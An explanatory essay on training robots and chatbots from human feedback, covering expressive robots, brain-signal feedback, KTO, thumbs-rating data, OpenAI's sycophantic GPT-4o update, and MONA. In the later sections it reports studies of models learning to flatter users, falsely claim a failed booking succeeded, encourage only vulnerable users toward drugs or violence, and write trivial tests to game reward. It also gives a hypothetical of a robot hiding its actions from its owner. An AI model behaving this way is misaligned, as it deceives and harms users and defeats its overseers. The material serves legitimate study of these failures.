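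Thomaz also tried expressive behaviour on a physical robot, Leonardo. Eighteen people taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them on. For half the people, the robot looked where they pointed and shrugged when it hadn't understood. For the others, it mostly stared straight ahead. The task took 105 seconds on average with the expressive robot and 176 with the other, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, though the gap is somewhat exaggerated because one person with the unexpressive robot ran into 11 errors. In sessions with at most one error, the expressive robot was slightly slower (90 seconds against 82). So the gestures mainly helped people catch misunderstandings early.

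Once a robot reveals its plans, people will react to them, just as a parent shouts before a child touches the stove. A robot that applies this feedback to its last movement will learn the wrong lesson. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) therefore gives TAMER a separate kind of feedback for intended actions, so the robot can learn to avoid an accident without having one first.

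Metz and colleagues describe a tension between accuracy and ease of understanding, so designers have to compromise on how much of the plan to show. A table with the probability of every route would be accurate, but few owners would read it while waiting for tea. A line of light on the floor along the intended route leaves out the alternatives, but the owner can understand it in time to object.

### Signals nobody means to send

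An interface could also read signals that people give without deliberate effort. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to use brain activity as feedback. When a person sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can detect an error-related potential, which has a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later, followed by a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. This response is faster than most button presses.

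The signal is hard to detect, though, because the electrodes record the sum of all the brain's activity, plus interference. Poole and Lee average 185 recordings from one person to show the two peaks clearly, but a robot has to recognise the signal in a single recording. Rare and surprising events also produce a positive peak at about 300 milliseconds, so a robot might mistake its owner's surprise at a clever shortcut for a sign that it made an error.

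Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms with a competent robot. Suppose the robot makes five mistakes in 100 movements, and the detector catches 80% of mistakes but also reacts to 10% of correct movements. The detector would raise four true alarms and about ten false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms would be right. If the robot treated each alarm as a "bad" press, most of the punishments would follow correct movements.

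Reading faces and tone of voice doesn't require electrodes, but it is also hard to tell what caused these signals. The owner may be frowning at her phone. The signals are more useful for telling whether she is paying attention. The robot can ignore her silence if a camera shows that she had her back to it, but silence while she is watching may be feedback. A rough measurement is enough for this, and a mistake does little harm.

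### A design for the tea robot

Nobody has tested the following design as a whole, but most of its parts come from the experiments above. Before each trip, the robot projects its planned route onto the floor and waits two seconds. The owner has a small handset with a map and four buttons.

| Control | What the owner means | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Tap on the map | "Go this way" | Takes that route on this trip, and learns it only if she then presses "good" |
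| "Good" or "bad" | A judgement of the plan or the latest movement | Stores a label |
| "Go back" | "Undo that" | Stops, reverses if that is safe, and stores a "bad" |
| "Thanks" | Encouragement | Plays a sound and learns nothing |

The robot learns from the labels with the Advise rule and estimates the owner's consistency as it goes. Advise assumes that the owner judges by a fixed standard, so the designer has to ask for one in the instructions, which could fit on a card: "Judge the route itself, not whether it is better than yesterday's. Use the map to tell the robot where to go. If you press nothing, the robot will not treat that as approval or disapproval." The last sentence is there because, in the Pac-Man study, telling people that silence meant approval made their labels less useful.

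If two routes seem about equally good, the robot projects both and asks her to tap one. It does this at most once per trip. Once a day, it also shows her a recorded trip to rate from 1 to 5, next to two earlier trips with the ratings she gave them. She can change the old ratings or skip the question.

A button press during the two-second wait applies to the plan. Once the robot is moving, a press applies to what it did 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. At half a metre per second, that covers the floor 10 to 40 centimetres back. At twice the speed, the stretch is twice as long, and the robot can no longer tell whether the press was about the edge of a puddle or the dry floor in front of it, so it should slow down near anything its owner might object to.

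The interface can fail while the owner presses buttons happily all day. Several checks would reveal this:

- The robot sometimes shows her the same recorded movement twice, a few days apart. If her labels agree 68% of the time, C is about 0.8, and if they agree 50% of the time, she might as well be guessing. Twenty repeats are too few to distinguish these reliably, but 100 are enough.
- Someone who has mixed up the buttons will agree with herself perfectly. With an empty cup, the robot therefore occasionally proposes a route straight through the puddle, and waits for an answer without setting off. A "good" means that she has misread either the light or the handset.
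- If she often presses "bad" and then immediately taps the map, she is probably using "bad" to steer. The map may be too slow or too hard to find.
- The robot records how long after it touches water she presses "bad". If many of these presses come more than 0.8 seconds later, the timing window is too short for her.
- Every month, she rates recorded trips from different weeks in random order, without seeing the dates or her old ratings. If she is pressing more buttons than ever and the recent trips score no better, the handset is keeping her busy without teaching the robot anything.

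## What happens when a product is trained on its users' approval?

The tea robot has one owner and can check how reliable she is by showing her the same recording twice. A chatbot gets approval from millions of strangers, who can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. The company collects these ratings for free, so they are a tempting substitute for paid raters' judgements.

### From a thumb to a changed model

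A company can train on thumbs in two ways. The indirect way starts with a reward model, R, which reads a prompt x and an answer y and predicts how users will react. If the probability of a thumbs-up is σ(R), the reward model learns by minimising

loss for thumbs-up = −log σ(R(x, y))

loss for thumbs-down = −log(1 − σ(R(x, y)))

Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model R scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The chatbot can train on any number of answers that no user has rated, but it will also find answers that R scores too highly.

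The direct method does not use R. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. It needs only a prompt, an answer and a label of good or bad. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used alternative, needs two answers to the same prompt and a choice between them, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rarely provide.

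KTO first measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

r = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares r with z₀, an estimate of how far the model has moved on answers in general. The value of an answer and the loss are

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

loss = λ − v

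where λ is λ_D or λ_U, the weights for good and bad labels, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. In words, KTO rewards the model for making good answers more likely than its general drift would, and bad ones less likely. It estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, and treats the result as a constant when it calculates the update:

θ ← θ ± α × λβσ(1 − σ) × ∇ log π(y | x)

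with a plus for good answers and a minus for bad ones. This is the COACH update with a press of +1 or −1 and an extra weight. The weight is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks in both directions. At β = 0.1, an answer whose r is 50 away from z₀ gets less than 3% of the maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, since a "good" for an answer the model now considers very unlikely may be a slip. It may also be a hard lesson that the model needs, in which case KTO largely ignores it.

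When one label is more common than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of good labels) / (λ_U × number of bad labels) ≤ 1.5

If 757 of 1,000 presses are thumbs-up and each thumbs-up has a weight (λ_D) of 1, each thumbs-down should have a weight (λ_U) between about 2.1 and 3.1. An even higher λ_U is suggested for tasks where avoiding bad answers matters most, such as preventing toxic ones.

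KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It still did better than DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples, although thumbs data is short of bad ones. Another test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margin of error was about four points, so the two methods tied, which is a good result for KTO given how much less data it used. None of these experiments used thumbs from a chatbot's users.

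Researchers have since used KTO on other kinds of model. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual. Its continued use is weak evidence of how well it compares with newer methods, and Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

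### Who presses the thumb

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The share of positive ratings averaged 79.8% overall. It was 75.7% in October 2024, dipped to 72.8% that December and reached 83.7% in October 2025. The rise may be due to better models or to a change in which users give ratings.

Users choose whether to rate an answer, so these percentages don't show how many answers people like. Suppose users like 60% of one chatbot's answers. They press thumbs-up on 3% of the answers they like and thumbs-down on 1.5% of the rest, so 75% of presses are positive. Users of a second chatbot like 90% of its answers, but they press thumbs-up on only 1% of those and thumbs-down on 3% of the rest, so 75% of presses are again positive. KTO's weights can balance the numbers of positive and negative labels, but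 they can't recover the opinions of people who pressed nothing.

Sharma and colleagues also used a language model to flag conversations that might disempower the user by leading her to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. Examples include an assistant confirming that someone is being followed, declaring a spouse a narcissist, or writing every message in a courtship. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations they analysed. But among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

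Among conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already, users gave well below average ratings to those in which they had acted against their values, but above average ratings to those in which they had come to believe something false. Acting against their values included sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Approval fell when people could see that something had gone wrong, and someone who has just adopted a false belief can't see that it is false.

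This comparison can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People looking for validation may give high ratings whatever the chatbot writes. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas, so it doesn't come only from people rating personal conversations higher than technical ones.

They also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing its highest-scoring answer from up to 32 for each of 360 invented prompts barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The model didn't share the apparent bias of users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings towards such answers, but it did little to counteract that bias.

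### What users know that a judge misses

A company that distrusts its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could ask a language model to judge the answers instead. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested what the company would lose. They planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped cause and effect, and had a model write feedback on the faulty answers. They also took 1,000 complaints and corrections from real chats. Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with the feedback and once without, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions.

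| Faulty answers | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, simulated feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, simulated feedback | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real chats, real feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real chats, real feedback | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

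The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the fault and the other revision didn't, so the judge should have chosen the fixed answer every time. It often chose the unfixed one or called a tie. This may partly explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi, who also relied on automated judges, found so little benefit from users' complaints on harder questions.

The results for planted errors are stronger than those for real chats, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and human checkers largely agreed with the automatic test of whether a revision had fixed it (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For real chats the kappa was only 0.24. In the real chats, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user had asked, which favours revisions written with the request in view and gives credit for obeying a user who is wrong. Don-Yehiya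 and colleagues had also filtered out about half of the real feedback as personal taste, such as requests for a vegan version of a recipe. Still, the planted errors show that a judge can overlook a correction that a user would notice at once.

### Learning every night from thanks

Most experiments on user feedback train a model once or a few times. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small Qwen3 models every night for weeks, with simulated users. Each day, a model carried out 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When attempts were judged by their true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two.

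Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to score users' reactions. An early version of this model scored politeness as success. One shopper, whose assistant had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the model gave this its top score. In three of the five runs, the assistants learned from failures like this on the first night and never recovered, and they mostly stopped buying anything.

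A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the runs trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had sunk to between 9 and 22. Failures made up no more than 10% of their lessons, so bad lessons don't obviously explain the decline. These runs found only about two usable lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't settle the cause, but suggests testing it by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

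The reader did worse in a customer-service test, where customers couldn't see the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all her upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly detected that she was pleased. In about 80% of the conversations it accepted for training, the agent had failed at the task but the customer was pleased. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successes it learned from were airline tasks. Each kind of training was run three times, so the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance, and the 80% figure is more reliable.

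### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

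The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

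The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to get those ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

The role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in causing the problem is less certain. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when the results of user trials are good.

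### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced more extreme behaviour in the laboratory, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had simulated users talk to it and rate it. They then used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process with the new model.

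In one scenario, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, people tempted by drugs or violence gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

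Most real people wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the users in the second scenario easy to exploit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them. If vulnerable users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, while one that can tell the two groups apart gets 100%. A safety test on typical users would find almost nothing wrong, and the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

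Two attempts at prevention had limited success. Mixing in safety training made little difference to the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

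The simulated users were built to be exploitable, and their profiles contained hints about which ones were gullible, so the experiment can't show how common this behaviour would be in a real product. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough to produce it, and a chatbot with a memory may well learn who they are. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback got better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

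### A second signal, or a later one

The obvious remedy is to make thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only part of the reward, but the result depends on how much weight they get. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.6 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the reward is accuracy plus w times approval, the frank answer earns more when w is below 1, and the flattering one earns more when w is above 1. Near that point, a small change in w reverses which answer the model learns to prefer, which fits OpenAI's account that its main reward signal lost influence.

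The second signal also has to cover what users can't see. A judge that reads only the visible conversation will miss a failed booking, just as the customer does, but a program that checks the booking record can detect it. There is no such record to check when a user asks whether to leave her husband.

Another remedy is to collect feedback later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, but hasn't tested this. Waiting would help with the regretted messages in the Claude data, but less with the false beliefs, because most of the people who had acted on them still held them.

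Rewarding a model for later approval also gives it a reason to influence the person giving it. In a third scenario from Williams and colleagues, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this scenario unrealistic, and it spanned only two exchanges. Over months, a model would have many more chances to shape what its users want.

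### Approving one step at a time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed removing that incentive with "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. TAMER, which ignores later feedback, chooses actions in much the same way. The agent takes later effects into account only insofar as the overseer does when rating an action, so it has no reason to set up a situation in which she will be easier to please. Christiano also expects mistakes to be milder, because an overseer who rates carelessly should get a careless agent rather than one working against her.

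Rating actions with a bare yes or no is risky because the ratings have to show how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, an agent has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she would rate a collapse at −200 and the detour at 0.9, crossing has an expected rating of about −1, so the agent takes the detour.

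Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of the whole discounted return, MONA maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. She has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

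Suppose the tea robot can shut the kitchen door so that its owner can't see it crossing the wet floor, and she presses "good" when the tea arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary reinforcement learning credits shutting the door with 0.9 of that later "good". Under MONA, the reward for shutting the door depends only on her opinion of that action, and she sees no use in it. Because later rewards don't count towards an action, the robot also can't profit from a positive reward cycle. But if a draught shuts the door, the robot can still earn a "good" by crossing the wet floor unseen.

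In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial test cases, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code was much better. The results held over ten runs, with automated grading in place of a human overseer. In other tests, multi-step cheating could return if the approval depended on the actual outcome. This is a problem for delayed judgement, which is useful because it takes outcomes into account.

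MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering its users, because a flattering reply earns a thumbs-up in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't solve sycophancy. MONA should remove the reward for schemes that take several messages, such as encouraging a user to do something risky so that she is in a better mood for the next rating, though the model may still have learned such habits elsewhere.

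MONA also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn a good plan if its overseer can't recognise that it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder until it won the game. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

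### Do written replies escape the problem?

Written feedback doesn't help when the user is mistaken. The customer who thanked the agent for cancelling her flights would also have pressed thumbs-up. In the Claude data, people who had come to believe conspiracy theories wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". SDPO learns from such replies, so it could make the model more likely to repeat the conspiracy claims.

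Words also add a source of error that buttons don't have. To train the model that interprets users' reactions, Kongsilp had a larger model write thousands of reactions and then label them. The larger model labelled half of its politely unhappy reactions and half of its sarcastic ones as approval.

Unlike a thumbs-down, a written reply sometimes contains a claim that a program can check. For example, a program can compare "You booked Tuesday and I said Thursday" with the request and the booking. Thanks seldom contain such a claim, so a company that trains on written replies has more reason to trust detailed complaints than praise. The customer with the flights will have a detailed complaint once the airline charges her for a trip she thought she had cancelled. She will probably type it into a new conversation, and the system will have to connect it with the one in which she said thank you.
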